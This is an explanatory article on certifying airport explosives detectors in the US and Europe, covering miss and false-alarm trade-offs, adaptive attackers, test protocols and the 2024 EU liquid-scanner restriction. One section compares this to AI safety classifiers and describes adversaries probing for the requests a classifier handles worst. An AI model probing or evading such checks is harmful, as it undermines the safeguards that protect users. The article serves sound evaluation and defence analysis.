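# Certifying airport threat detectors against attackers who adapt, and what it teaches about testing AI safety classifiers

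## What do airport threat detectors do, and who are they up against?

Airport threat detectors are machines that search passengers and their bags for explosives and other weapons before a flight. Bombs are the chief worry. *Development of Inert, Polymer-Bonded Simulants for Explosives Detection Systems* lists the three deadliest aircraft bombings of the past 40 years, which killed 329 people on Air India Flight 182 in 1985, 270 on Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and 224 on Metrojet Flight 9268 in 2015. In November 2001, in response to the September 11 attacks, the US Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and required every checked bag on US flights to be scanned for explosives by the end of 2002. European Union law also requires all baggage to be screened before loading.

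In *Oversight Hearing*, McNeill (2026), then TSA's most senior official, reported that 906.7 million passengers went through screening in 2025. They brought about 2.1 billion cabin bags and checked in another 480 million. Officers cannot open that many bags, so they rely on machines to search them automatically and pick out the few that need a closer look. Before TSA buys a new model of explosives detector, a government laboratory must certify that it meets the agency's detection requirements.

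### The machines

Most checked bags go through computed tomography (CT), a technique adapted from hospital scanners. Martz and Crawford explain how it works in *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies* (2009). An X-ray source and a set of detectors turn around the bag, and a computer reconstructs cross-sections of the contents. Software then separates the image into objects and estimates each one's density and mass, and in some models its atomic number. If those values fall in the range of a known explosive and there is enough of the material, the machine raises an alarm. TSA calls a certified machine of this type an "explosives detection system". But a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, pointed out in a 2013 study of false alarms that CT estimates the properties of materials and cannot detect explosives as such, and that some harmless materials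 have the same properties as explosives.

In September 2018 American airports had 1,658 of these machines, each costing roughly $900,000, according to *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. CT for cabin bags came later. It produces a three-dimensional image that the officer can rotate, while the older X-ray machines give two flat views. In *Oversight Hearing*, McNeill (2025) counted 968 CT scanners for cabin bags at 255 of the country's 432 commercial airports in April 2025, and did not expect the rollout to finish until 2043.

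Body scanners, which TSA calls advanced imaging technology, look for metallic and non-metallic objects under a passenger's clothing without physical contact. Bottled liquid scanners distinguish dangerous liquids from ordinary ones, usually at a second stage of screening. For trace detection, an officer wipes a hand or a bag with a swab, and a machine analyses the swab for tiny residues of explosive. At some airports, trace detection is also the main method for screening checked bags.

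### From a measurement to an alarm

Each of these detectors gives one of two results, alarm or no alarm. If there is no alarm, a checked bag goes to the aircraft. If there is an alarm, an officer looks at the image on a screen and may clear the bag despite the alarm. If the officer cannot clear it from the image, colleagues open the bag or test it for traces of explosives. If they still cannot explain the alarm, they call a bomb disposal team.

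Three measures describe how well a detector performs. The probability of detection is the share of real threats of a given kind on which the detector raises an alarm. The miss rate is one minus the probability of detection, though the term can also describe a whole checkpoint, including its officers. The probability of false alarm is the share of harmless items on which the detector raises an alarm. If testers send 200 bags with explosives through a scanner and it alarms on 180, the probability of detection is 90 percent and the miss rate is 10 percent. If they send through 1,000 harmless bags and it alarms on 150, the probability of false alarm is 15 percent.

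Throughput, the number of items a machine can handle in an hour, matters almost as much to an airport. According to Martz and Crawford, the American requirement for checked bags is at least 450 an hour, or one every eight seconds. Airports may run several scanners in parallel to meet it. The 450 figure excludes the time officers spend on alarms.

The probability of detection is always specific to one kind of threat. A scanner may do very well on one explosive and less well on another, and a single average hides the difference.

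### Misses against false alarms

The designer of a detector cannot reduce misses and false alarms independently. Suppose software combines all of a scanner's measurements into one number, which tends to be higher when an explosive is present. Harmless items and explosives have different ranges of values, but the ranges overlap. Someone has to choose a threshold, and every item that scores above it sets off an alarm.

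The National Research Council's *Existing and Potential Standoff Explosives Detection Techniques* (2004) illustrates this with an invented detector. Harmless items score 10 on average and explosives 15, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. Three possible thresholds then give these results:

| Threshold | Explosives missed | Harmless items that alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 50% |
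| 12 | 2.3% | 9% |
| 14 | 25% | 0.4% |

Only the detector's threshold changes from row to row, yet the miss rate rises from almost nothing to one in four. A machine that alarms on every bag misses nothing, so a buyer learns little from a low miss rate without also knowing the false alarm rate.

To improve on both counts, engineers have to shrink the overlap. They can measure a property on which explosives and harmless goods differ more, or measure the same property more exactly. The National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998) lists sources of measurement error, including random noise in the X-ray signal, clutter in the bag and slow drift in the electronics. Spending more time on each bag also helps. The 2013 committee remarked that with unlimited time, estimates of mass and density would be nearly perfect, but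 screening would then be too slow for an airport queue. New software can sometimes shrink the overlap without new hardware. In its review of 2023, TSA reported that a new algorithm for nearly 1,000 body scanners significantly reduced false alarms and improved accuracy.

Where the overlap remains, someone has to decide whether to tolerate more missed threats or more false alarms. TSA puts detection first and, as the 2013 committee noted, accepts a high level of false alarms as a result.

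### Why nearly every alarm is false

Outsiders do not know how high that level may be, because the government classifies the detection standards that contain TSA's requirements. These standards specify what a machine must find, in what amount, how often, and with how many false alarms at most. Public studies use letters in place of the numbers. The National Academies' *Bulk Explosives Detection*, written when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still ran the programme, gives the required detection rate as X and the permitted false alarm rate as Y.

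TSA told GAO in September 2019 that it screened about 1.4 million checked bags a day, and the total for 2025 works out to about 1.3 million a day. At the 2019 volume, a false alarm rate of 20 percent, assumed here for illustration, would produce 280,000 false alarms a day. If one of those bags held a bomb and the scanner caught it, that would be one true alarm among some 280,000.

Even a much better detector would have this problem. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of explosives and alarms on only 1 percent of harmless bags, and that one bag in a million holds a bomb, which is surely far too high. Only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real, because bombs are so rare that 1 percent of the harmless bags far outnumber 99 percent of the bombs. People often confuse the probability of false alarm, which is 1 percent in this example, with the share of alarms that are false, which is 99.99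 percent.

All those alarms need staff. In the first of several FAA trials of an early CT scanner at San Francisco and Atlanta airports in the 1990s, officers took 50 seconds on average to resolve an alarm, and less in later trials. At 50 seconds each, 280,000 alarms a day take nearly 3,900 hours of work. TSA told the 2013 committee that every percentage point of false alarms cost the government millions of dollars a year. This creates constant pressure to raise the threshold and get fewer alarms, but a higher threshold also means more misses, which nobody at the airport sees.

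### An opponent who reacts

Aviation engineers have long experience with rare, deadly dangers such as metal fatigue. Cracks grow in an airframe under repeated loads, and inspectors look for them with instruments that, like threat detectors, miss some and raise false alarms. But cracks grow where the stress is, regardless of which spots the instrument covers worst. If inspectors find 95 percent of cracks this year, they can expect to find about 95 percent of similar cracks next year, so a test on a fair sample of cracks is a good guide to how well the instrument will detect future ones.

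A person who wants to bring a bomb on board is under no such constraint. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and chooses the attack it handles worst. Suppose a scanner detects 95 percent of one explosive and 75 percent of another. If attackers used the two equally often, the miss rate would be 15 percent. An attacker who learns which explosive the scanner misses more often will use that one, and the miss rate will be 25 percent. The average is the wrong measure here because it assumes a mix of attacks that the attacker can change.

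The same freedom undermines the usual way of estimating risk. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, treats risk as a function of threat (how likely an attack is), vulnerability (how open the target is to it) and consequence (how much harm would follow). For metal fatigue, an engineer can estimate threat and vulnerability separately. With an adaptive attacker, the two are linked, because an attack on a weakness becomes more likely once the weakness is known. This is also why detection standards are secret, while fatigue data for aircraft alloys are published in handbooks.

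It is harder to say how closely real attackers fit the description. Some know very little about the machines they face, but there is evidence that attackers have adapted over the years. GAO's auditors describe a shift among terrorists in the early 2000s from military and conventional explosives to homemade ones, which existing scanners were less able to distinguish from harmless goods. Officials do plan for attackers who adapt. At a House hearing in January 2026, *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*, Pedro Allende, the department's head of science and technology, described threats to the country in general as increasingly "complex, adaptive, and technology-enabled".

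### Who tests, and who checks the testers

TSA sets the detection standards, buys the machines and runs or oversees screening at US commercial airports. It took over aviation security from the FAA, so older studies refer to the FAA. The Transportation Security Laboratory in Atlantic City, New Jersey, tests machines for TSA but is part of the DHS Science and Technology Directorate. Krenzien calls it the only laboratory designated for TSA's certification tests in *Transportation Security Laboratory Overview*.

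Two watchdogs supply much of what the public knows about how screening performs afterwards. The DHS Office of Inspector General is part of the department but conducts independent audits and inspections of its programmes (DHS OIG, *OIG Guide*). It also runs covert tests, in which testers try to carry simulated threats through a working checkpoint without warning the staff. Roth (2015), then the inspector general, told Congress that covert testing had helped expose failures in passenger and baggage screening. GAO is outside the department, works for Congress and examines how agencies spend public money.

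The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) is an organisation of 44 member states. Its *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* describes a programme in which laboratories in several of those states test equipment by common methods. ECAC only evaluates the equipment, and national authorities decide what their airports may use. TSA joined the programme as an associated authority in June 2025.

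### The comparison with AI

An AI safety classifier is a model that checks the inputs or outputs of an AI system and blocks content it classifies as dangerous, such as help with building a weapon. It typically gives each text a score and blocks the text if the score crosses a threshold.

The developers of such classifiers therefore face the trade-off in the table above. Their traffic is also overwhelmingly harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate turns away many honest users. Their opponents adapt as well. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can search for the kind of request the classifier handles worst, after its developer has finished testing it. Airport security has had to deal with this combination since the 1990s, and government auditors have published much of the record, including poor results.

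## How is a detector certified in the United States?

American certification of explosives detectors grew out of the Lockerbie bombing and an unsuccessful first response to it. In September 1989, nine months after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, the FAA issued a rule that let it order airlines to screen checked bags on international flights with an approved machine. The candidate was a thermal neutron analysis device, which measures the nitrogen in a bag. In May 1990 a presidential commission criticised its detection and its false alarm rate. The National Academy of Sciences and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment then advised the FAA to require detection of much smaller amounts of explosive, but said no single technology could yet do this. The FAA gives this history in *Explosive Detection Systems; Proposed Criteria for Certification* (1992).

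Congress responded in November 1990 with the Aviation Security Improvement Act, whose central provision is still in force in Title 49 (Transportation) of the U.S. Code. The government may require the purchase of a detector only after the head of the responsible agency, then the FAA and now TSA, certifies that it can detect, "under realistic air carrier operating conditions", the amounts, configurations and types of explosive likely to be used to cause catastrophic damage to an airliner. The agency must base its decision on tests and develop the test protocols with outside scientists.

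The word "likely" makes the legal definition of an adequate detector depend on a forecast about attackers, which someone in government has to make.

### The FAA's criteria

The FAA proposed its criteria in November 1992 and issued the final version in September 1993. It chose the explosives a machine must find by reviewing the materials used in past attacks and attempts, and by taking advice from the FBI, the CIA and the Departments of Defense and State. It promised to amend the list if the threat changed. A list compiled this way covers attackers who resemble earlier ones and any other threats the agencies foresaw.

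The public part of the criteria defines an explosives detection system as an automated device or combination of devices. "Automated" means that the system does not depend on human skill, vigilance or judgement before the first alarm. Detection must not depend on the explosive's shape, position or orientation. The FAA would certify only complete systems, and manufacturers had to pay for the tests.

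Two classified tables set minimum detection rates for each category of explosive and overall, so a good average was not enough to pass. But a machine could still detect some materials within a category more easily than others.

The FAA's *Explosives Detection Systems* (1998) opened a second route to certification, for machines that find detonators instead of the main charge. The Air Line Pilots Association objected that detonators were too hard to find in a cluttered bag and would get harder to find as terrorists became more sophisticated. The FAA answered that its research showed detection was possible, and that neither a detonator nor an explosive charge was likely to bring down an aircraft without the other.

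### The test protocol

In March 1990 the FAA set up a group of independent consultants to test the neutron device at Kennedy airport in New York. It then asked them to write a general test protocol. A committee of the National Academies revised their draft, and the National Research Council published the revised protocol in *Detection of Explosives for Commercial Aviation Security* (1993). The FAA based its management plan for certification testing on this protocol and released a draft of the plan in June 1993.

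The National Academies' *Testing Protocols and Performance Criteria* recommended that an organisation outside the FAA do all certification testing. The committee expected pressure on the testers, because the market was large and the FAA had paid to develop some of the competing technologies. Its second choice was an office inside the FAA, shielded from the agency's other interests and supervised by an outside board. The FAA kept the tests at its own Technical Center in Atlantic City. *Transportation Security Laboratory*, a presentation by the laboratory's director, Hallowell, reports that the programme had a test director's office separate from research and development, and that an independent third party oversaw the tests.

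The protocol printed by the National Research Council covers only the automated part of a detector. The manufacturer first tests the machine, and the agency reviews the results before accepting the machine. The agency then supplies the bags, explosives and staff. The council's committee proposed a standard set of about 1,000 bags, drawn from lost luggage and sorted by material, weight and season, because people pack differently in winter and summer.

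Certification calls for real explosives. Where explosives are not allowed, as at most airports, testers may use simulants, harmless materials with the same measured properties. They must first run each simulant and the explosive it replaces through the machine repeatedly, in the same bag and position, and compare the readings statistically.

Before the test, the manufacturer may examine the standard bags and threats, or duplicates of them, to choose the alarm threshold. The test is pass or fail, and nobody may change the settings once it starts. The testers place the explosives themselves and disconnect the machine from outside computers. They also run control bags before, during and after each day's work to check that the readings have not drifted. The manufacturer does not learn where the explosives are or how often each type occurs.

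These rules make cheating hard and allow a fair comparison between manufacturers. They also make certification a static test, meaning its cases are fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker can study the finished machine before attacking.

The committee saw this problem and wanted the FAA's standard to describe the countermeasures that terrorists would probably adopt once they knew the general nature of the equipment. It also assumed that experts would analyse each machine's vulnerability to such countermeasures before the test. If a machine proved sensitive to the position of the explosive, the protocol suggested further trials in the least favourable positions. These steps make the test harder, but they cover only the countermeasures that someone has thought of beforehand.

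### The first certified machines

Congress wanted new equipment in airports by November 1993, but GAO reported the following year that the FAA had missed that goal. The first machine to pass certification was the CTX-5000, a CT scanner made by InVision Technologies, in December 1994. According to FlightGlobal, the research behind it took nine years, and the FAA had spent $90 million on explosives detection. In Deseret News' *Explosives tracker certified* (1994), Bruce Butterworth, the FAA's director of civil aviation security, explained the delay by saying "it's all physics". He said it was very hard to find a very small amount of explosive reliably, with few false alarms, at a bearable cost.

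The National Academies' *Baseline Characteristics of Explosives-Detection Systems Based on X-ray-Computed Tomography* publishes later results for two InVision scanners, with each result based on 600 threat trials and 1,000 harmless bags. Because the true rates are secret, the figures are percentages of the required detection rate and of the permitted false alarm rate.

| Scanner and mode | Detection (required = 100) | False alarms (maximum = 100) | Bags per hour |
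|---|---|---|---|
| CTX-5000 SP | 106 | 90 | 245 |
| CTX-5500 DS, SURE98 | 106 | 60 | 264 |
| CTX-5500 DS, CERT98 | 100 | 95 | 362 |

The CTX-5500 DS appears twice because the FAA certified it in two modes. In the faster mode it barely met the detection requirement and had many more false alarms. A certificate therefore applies to a configuration, the exact combination of hardware, detection software and operating procedure that the laboratory tested. None of these scanners alone reached the required 450 bags an hour. Presumably they could still qualify because the FAA's definition of a system allows a combination of devices.

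The law calls for realistic test conditions, but in 1999 a National Academies panel found that the certification test was not realistic enough. The harmless test bags lacked many of the foods and liquids that passengers pack, which could explain why false alarms at airports were about 50 percent above the certification standard. Testers also counted any alarm on a bag containing a bomb as a detection, even if a harmless object had triggered it. The panel asked the FAA to record whether the machine had located the explosive and to consider making airport trials part of certification.

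### From a new explosive to a detection standard

TSA's process now begins well before any machine reaches the laboratory. According to a 2019 GAO audit, it can start with intelligence about a credible new homemade explosive. By 2019 the government had ranked about 300 explosives as the most likely threats to aviation, using factors such as availability and stability.

The DHS Science and Technology Directorate works out the material's physical and chemical properties, estimating some of them by computer. It also detonates samples and compares the blast with that of known explosives to calculate the threat mass, the smallest amount that counts as a danger to aircraft.

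A homemade explosive has no single recipe, and the directorate cannot test every version. It supplies data on the possible formulations, and TSA chooses representative ones to test. According to a footnote in the audit, the directorate concentrates on working mixtures "within the adversary's expected technical abilities".

Such a limit makes sense because the number of conceivable mixtures is enormous, and a detector built to find all of them would probably alarm on many more harmless goods. But the limit depends on an estimate of what attackers can do, and attackers have every reason to improve. If the estimate is too low, the certification test is unlikely to expose the error, because the test threats come from the same list. A machine may still detect an untested formulation whose properties are close enough to those of the samples, but the certificate gives no assurance of that.

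Once TSA has chosen, the directorate prepares samples and scans them with a high-resolution CT scanner and an explosives detection system. The Transportation Security Laboratory verifies the data, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, part of the Department of Energy, analyses them. Livermore then plots each sample as a point on a chart of density against effective atomic number, which is an average over the elements in a material. On this chart it draws a "region of responsibility", the area that detectors are responsible for. Developers write software to recognise materials inside the region.

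TSA sets the final boundary after discussion with the directorate. A wide region allows for measurement error and variation between batches, but it also includes more harmless goods. The trade-off between misses and false alarms therefore arises before any manufacturer sets a threshold.

TSA then drafts a detection standard for each type of screening technology, and its senior management reviews and approves each standard. Officials also check whether machines already at airports can detect the material. If the machines can, TSA still writes the standard but does not commission new software.

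GAO's auditors examined the seven material assessments behind new standards from fiscal years 2014 to 2018. The directorate had followed the same testing procedure in all seven, but in five of them TSA and the directorate had not consistently documented key steps, such as how laboratories prepared the samples. One assessment noted that the method used to make the material could affect whether machines detect it, but left out which method was used. A senior TSA official told the auditors that he had requested new blast tests because the values in an older standard looked more conservative than expected. He could find no record of how his predecessors had arrived at those values.

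GAO criticized the records and did not judge whether the tests were sufficient. Poor records still matter for security because, if a new variant of a known explosive appears, officials need to know exactly which samples the standard is based on before they can say whether it covers the variant. DHS agreed to GAO's recommendations.

### From the standard to the purchase list

TSA does not have to buy anything after a standard is approved. The agency first considers whether manufacturers can meet it, whether a better technology is on the way and whether existing machines already do most of what the standard requires. If TSA goes ahead, it turns the standard into detection requirements for manufacturers. In the cases GAO reviewed, development, testing and deployment took two to seven years.

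Manufacturers rarely take the final test without preparation. Jason Stairs, a branch manager at the Transportation Security Laboratory, said in Federal News Network's *Explosive discussion with the Transportation Security Lab's Jason Stairs* that the laboratory tests a machine and tells the company where it falls short, and the company improves it and returns, sometimes over several years. The laboratory also keeps a copy of each certified system. When intelligence points to a new threat, TSA can ask whether machines already in the field would detect it, and the laboratory tests its copy. This makes certification less static than the 1993 protocol suggests, but only for threats the government knows about.

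Three stages of formal testing follow. The Transportation Security Laboratory runs the certification test to determine whether the machine detects each category of explosive at the required rate. If it does, TSA certifies the machine. TSA's Systems Integration Facility then tests other requirements, such as reliability and ease of maintenance. Finally, TSA installs units at selected airports to test how effective and suitable they are in a realistic environment and how well they resist cyberattacks. These airport trials partly address the Academies' 1999 criticism.

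When a machine passes, TSA adds it to its qualified products list and can then award a contract. TSA tests machines again after production and after installation to check that the manufacturer has built and configured them consistently.

In GAO's description, assumptions about the attacker enter mainly at the beginning, through intelligence and the choice of formulations. No later stage includes an opponent who looks for new ways past the finished machine, though classified test plans may include one.

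### A published example: trace detectors

TSA published a summary of its requirements for trace detectors in the Federal Register (2002), but it keeps the detection requirements and the maximum rate of nuisance alarms secret. Under the published requirements, a detector must process at least 180 samples an hour, display the name of the explosive it has found, and be available for use 95 percent of the time. One person must be able to move it and have it working again within an hour.

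A nuisance alarm can come from a harmless substance that the machine cannot distinguish from an explosive, or from real traces of explosive when there is no bomb. So the machine may have measured correctly, but the officer still has to deal with an innocent passenger.

Under the notice, a detector is tested at an airport, then in a laboratory, then at an airport again. The manufacturer must use the detector on more than 4,000 bags at an airport before the laboratory will accept it. On request, TSA provides up to 100 test articles for this stage, and the manufacturer can use the results to choose the alarm threshold. The manufacturer must then report the detector's nuisance alarms at the threshold it will use in the laboratory. If the detector passes the laboratory test, TSA takes the same configuration to an airport and samples at least 1,000 passengers' bags.

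The 2002 criteria also require a trace detector to perform when representative staff use it in working conditions. Unlike a CT scanner, which raises its alarm without help, a trace detector depends on someone wiping the right surface in the right way. The underlying assumption is that attackers who handle explosives leave residue behind. According to Stairs, even the laboratory's own experts, with the right equipment, find it very difficult to leave none.

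### Independent testing companies

The laboratory that tests TSA's machines belongs to the same department as TSA, so the outside organisation that the Academies' committee wanted has never taken over certification. To save time and money, TSA introduced third-party testing in 2013, in which an independent company verifies that a system meets certain requirements. GAO's *TSA Acquisitions* (2020) found only five uses in seven years. In three of them, TSA sent manufacturers to outside testers after their systems failed TSA's own tests. In the other two, TSA used outside testers to check that installed systems worked properly.

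Officials and manufacturers gave GAO two main reasons why third-party testing was rarely used. The manufacturer has to pay for it, and TSA had been reluctant to accept outside results in place of its own, so a company could pay for outside testing and still have to go through TSA's. GAO recommended that TSA measure whether third-party testing saved time. TSA set up measures in December 2020, but no manufacturer has chosen third-party testing since. In May 2025, after manufacturers had confirmed that outside testing cost substantially more than their other options, a senior TSA official ordered staff to stop tracking it.

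### Software updates and automatic recognition

A certificate covers one configuration, so it may no longer apply if the machine changes. Under the 2002 criteria, a manufacturer needs TSA's written approval before it changes the hardware or software of a deployed trace detector, and TSA decides whether the change requires a new certification.

TSA has used a shorter procedure for a new model of a certified checkpoint CT scanner. In a letter to the manufacturer, Smiths Detection, a TSA systems engineer named Quinones accepted the new model because it met the same detection requirements as the old one in a "Differential Regression Test". In software engineering, a regression test checks that a change has not broken something that worked before. The certification covers the new model only in its "as-tested" configuration, with one named version of the software. Outsiders usually cannot check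 which versions are approved. For example, TSA's *Air Cargo Screening Technology List* (2021) names approved cargo machines but leaves the software versions to a restricted edition.

Software matters more as TSA moves from flat X-ray images to CT at the checkpoint. According to DHS OIG (2021), TSA began that programme in November 2017 to detect a broader range of explosives and replace more than 2,000 older machines. TSA also wants software to recognise other prohibited items. Slides hosted by ALERT, a research centre at Northeastern University, describe its plan to add them through machine learning, in which software learns from example images instead of following rules that engineers write. In a report to Congress, TSA listed one such product, Pangiam's Project Dartmouth, among the technologies it had assessed. An assessment is less than a certification; in Hallowell's account, the laboratory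 uses assessments to judge a system against interim measures and guide further development.

By August 2026, TSA had certified at least one machine-learning software product that looks for prohibited items in carry-on bags, according to the company announcement *Smiths Detection CT software achieves TSA Level 2AB certification* (Pack, 2026). Smiths Detection describes Level 2AB as TSA's most rigorous explosives standard for checkpoints. Because the standard covers explosives, certification doesn't show how well the software recognises guns or knives, and the announcement gives no detection or false alarm rates. A retrained model is a new software version, so TSA will have to decide each time how much of the test to repeat.

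TSA is looking for ways to supplement the certification test. In May 2026 the United States submitted a working paper, ICAO's *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), to a regional meeting of aviation directors. It describes using synthetic images both to train detection software and to "augment certification testing". Synthetic images could let testers try far more combinations of bag and threat than they could pack by hand. But, as with simulants in 1993, a detector may not respond to the substitute as it would to the real thing. If developers and testers use the same image generator, software could also score well by learning the generator's peculiarities, and testers would need trials with real explosives to find that out.

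## How does Europe approve detectors, and why did it restrict scanners it had approved?

In 2008 ECAC set up the Common Evaluation Process, which tests detectors against European standards but leaves approval to each state's aviation authority. For years, the authorities approached approval very differently. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2016) includes a 2012 survey of what authorities required from manufacturers bidding for contracts. Of the 27 that replied, 20 listed a pass in ECAC's programme, 12 listed approval by another state, five listed approval by TSA, and one had no requirement. ECAC's test methods were not legally binding, so any state could demand further tests, and a machine approved in one country might not qualify in another.

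### How ECAC tests a detector

A manufacturer applies to ECAC's secretariat, and a management group of national officials assigns the machine to a laboratory. ECAC (2025) lists seven laboratories: two in Germany, one each in Britain, France, Spain and the Netherlands, and the Transportation Security Laboratory in the United States. A Swiss laboratory has since joined, according to ECAC's *CEP test centres review testing activities and strengthen coordination for 2026 activities* (2026). In 2016 the Commission reported that manufacturers could choose their laboratory freely. The management group now rotates the work among the laboratories, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to seek out a lenient one.

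A full test starts with a short trial to see whether the machine is good enough to justify the expense of further testing. If it isn't, the manufacturer gets one chance to change it. The main phase is a detailed statistical test against the standard. An exploratory phase then covers other properties that may matter at an airport but do not count towards the result.

The standards are classified, as in the United States. The manufacturer trains the laboratory's staff but may not attend the test. The laboratory explains the results only orally and uses codes for the threats, so a manufacturer may learn that its machine does badly on one threat without learning which one.

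A machine passes only if at least six members of the management group endorse the laboratory's report, including three whose own laboratories take part in the programme. ECAC then sends the report to all its member states and the Commission, and adds the machine's name to a published list. If a machine fails, ECAC's published procedure provides only for a letter to the manufacturer.

A laboratory can test new detection software without new scans if the hardware is unchanged and an earlier full test used the same method. It runs the software on the raw data from that test. This saves time, but it can only show how the software handles the threats and bags in that data.

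All these tests take place in laboratories. Apart from one category, explosive vapour detectors, ECAC's programme has no equivalent of TSA's airport trials.

### The EU stamp

EU countries have a further layer of approval. Under Implementing Regulation 2015/1998, which sets detailed aviation security rules, the Commission can give a machine an "EU stamp" that allows airports throughout the Union to install and use it. According to ECAC, the Commission has required machines to pass ECAC's programme first since January 2020. A machine that passes gets a provisional stamp automatically, which lasts until the Commission makes a final decision.

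States can still approve equipment themselves as an exception, but the European Commission (2021) decided that such equipment should not automatically receive the stamp. Britain, which is in ECAC but no longer in the EU, keeps its own lists of approved machines. The lists in the Department for Transport's *Aviation security screening approved equipment list* (2013) rely on tests in Britain and at other laboratories that ECAC recognises.

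The Commission can suspend a machine's stamp without notice if it receives information that the machine does not meet its standard. Until 2024, a suspension stopped airports from installing more units, but they could keep using the ones they had if they took extra precautions.

### What an approval covers

As in the United States, a pass covers only one configuration. Each entry in ECAC's public lists also specifies the operating concept (the rules for using the machine, such as what passengers must take out of their bags) and the trays, which go through the scanner with the bags and can affect detection.

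Cabin-bag scanners can meet one of three standards. With a C1 scanner, passengers take out both electronics and liquids. With C2 they can leave laptops in the bag, and with C3 they can leave liquids in as well. In its list of July 2026, ECAC (2026) has ten entries for a single Smiths Detection scanner, the HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX. These are five of them, with the limits on liquids that applied at that date:

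| First listed | Detection software | Standard | What may stay in the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 20-14-00 or 20-20-00 | C1 | Neither laptops nor liquids |
| March 2018 | 20-10-00 | C2 | Laptops |
| October 2018 | 20-27-00 | C3 | Laptops, and liquids up to 100 ml |
| February 2021 | 20-50-00 | C3 | Laptops, and liquids up to 100 ml |
| July 2025 | 20-71-00 | C3 | Laptops, and liquids up to 2 litres |

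The scanner hardware is the same in every row. Most of the progress from C1 to C3 came from software, so passengers and airport managers can learn very little from a machine's name about what it can find.

A machine's test result stays valid until the standard it met expires. The list of checked-bag scanners from ECAC (2026) still includes a machine that passed in April 2010, because it met standard 3, which remains valid. Many newer entries meet standard 3.1, which requires a test that is only exploratory under standard 3. Once a standard expires, EU states may not use machines that meet no newer standard, and ECAC advises its other members against using them. A machine can therefore lose its approval even if nobody has changed it or found a new fault in it.

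ECAC has also added a category for systems that automatically detect prohibited items, with a list dated April 2026. The category allows direct testing of how well software recognises guns or knives, which a certificate for an explosives standard does not cover.

### Suspending one scanner, then restricting them all

Since 2006, air passengers in Europe have mostly had to carry liquids in containers of 100 ml or less. C3 scanners were supposed to make this rule unnecessary by finding liquid explosives inside a packed bag. Airports in cities including Rome and Amsterdam installed the scanners and relaxed the rule, according to the BBC's *UK and EU airports are sticking with 100ml liquid rule*.

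On 23 April 2024 the European Commission suspended the stamp of one configuration, the HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX with software 20-50-00. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1177* (2024) attributes the suspension to "technical information" that this configuration did not meet the required performance for liquids. ECAC had listed it as meeting C3 more than three years earlier. Airports could keep using the units they had, but only for liquid containers of up to 330 ml.

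Britain was stricter. Taylor reports in *Security retightened on liquids at airports* that the government brought back the 100 ml limit at all British airports from 9 June 2024, with less than two days' notice. Its deadline for major airports to install the new scanners had passed only eight days earlier.

On 29 July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024) limited every C3 scanner the Commission had approved to containers of up to 100 ml, starting on 1 September. The Commission wrote that national authorities and laboratories had validated the technical information, and that the existing configurations needed revision to improve their performance. It repealed the April decision because the new limit also covered the machine in that decision.

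### Why had the scanners passed?

The Commission did not publicly explain the fault. *100ml limit on liquids to return to all EU airports from September* (Montero Lopez, 2024) describes a technical report that the Commission sent to ECAC in May 2024. According to this account, the scanners' software could not guarantee reliable results for containers above 330 ml. A Commission spokesperson insisted that nobody had questioned the scanners' performance, which is hard to reconcile with the April decision.

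Richard Thompson, a vice-president at Smiths Detection, told Taylor in *Why restrictions remain on liquids in cabin bags* that the regulator had asked for additional tests, rewritten the test method and challenged all the manufacturers to rewrite their algorithms. He would not say what the new tests involved, because the information is sensitive.

A manufacturer has an interest in blaming the test, but other evidence fits his account. The Commission restricted every maker's scanners, which would be odd if only one maker had a problem. When ECAC eventually cleared a scanner for larger containers, it relied on a test method from outside its own programme. Several makers' machines probably shared a weakness that the original tests were not demanding enough to reveal. If so, the scanners had passed those tests properly.

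*EC reinstates liquid rules for airports using C3 scanners* (Bielby, 2024) reports that the Commission also said it was dealing with a temporary technical issue and not responding to a new threat. By that account, officials had learned something about the detectors, not about attackers.

### Restricting a machine without removing it

The Commission called the 100 ml limit a precaution. If it had waited for new tests of each configuration, airports would have relied on doubtful machines to check large bottles. A single limit for the whole class let officials act before they knew how badly each model performed. The regulation gives no reason for lowering the limit from 330 ml to 100 ml, but 100 ml had the practical advantage of already being the rule at every checkpoint with older equipment. Taylor suspects that Britain chose it for this reason.

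The regulation let airports keep the scanners but changed how they could use them. Staff could still screen bags with laptops and small liquids inside. The Commission also relaxed the rule on suspensions. It can now let airports install new units of a suspended machine if they take the same extra precautions as for existing ones. If the Commission could only have approved the scanners fully or withdrawn approval, it would have had to tolerate a known weakness or close working checkpoints.

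It did not treat the matter as an emergency, though. It gave airports a month to prepare, during the peak summer season, whereas the British government had given them less than two days.

The restriction mainly hurt airports that had bought the scanners early. Their trade association said there were about 350 of these scanners in 13 EU countries, the BBC reported. ACI EUROPE's *Changes to EU regulation restrict the use of new generation baggage scanners* (2024) estimated that a C3 scanner cost eight times as much to buy as the X-ray machine it replaced, and four times as much to maintain. The association's director general, Olivier Jankovec, said airports had invested in good faith after the EU approved the equipment without restrictions. They now had to pay for extra staff and had slower queues, while getting little of the benefit.

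The association also complained that there was no timetable and no process for lifting the limit. The regulation set no dates, but it did contain a process. Manufacturers were to revise their configurations and submit them to ECAC's laboratories, and the Commission could then lift the limit for each configuration that passed. An airport could do little to hurry its supplier or the laboratories.

### The slow return of larger bottles

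Thompson said Smiths had rewritten its algorithms within a couple of months, but that getting them through the laboratories took "ages". He also said other countries kept their restrictions even when the German authorities were satisfied with a test. Part of the delay may be explained by ECAC's rule that laboratories can reuse stored scans only if the test method has stayed the same. A new method would have required new scans of real threats.

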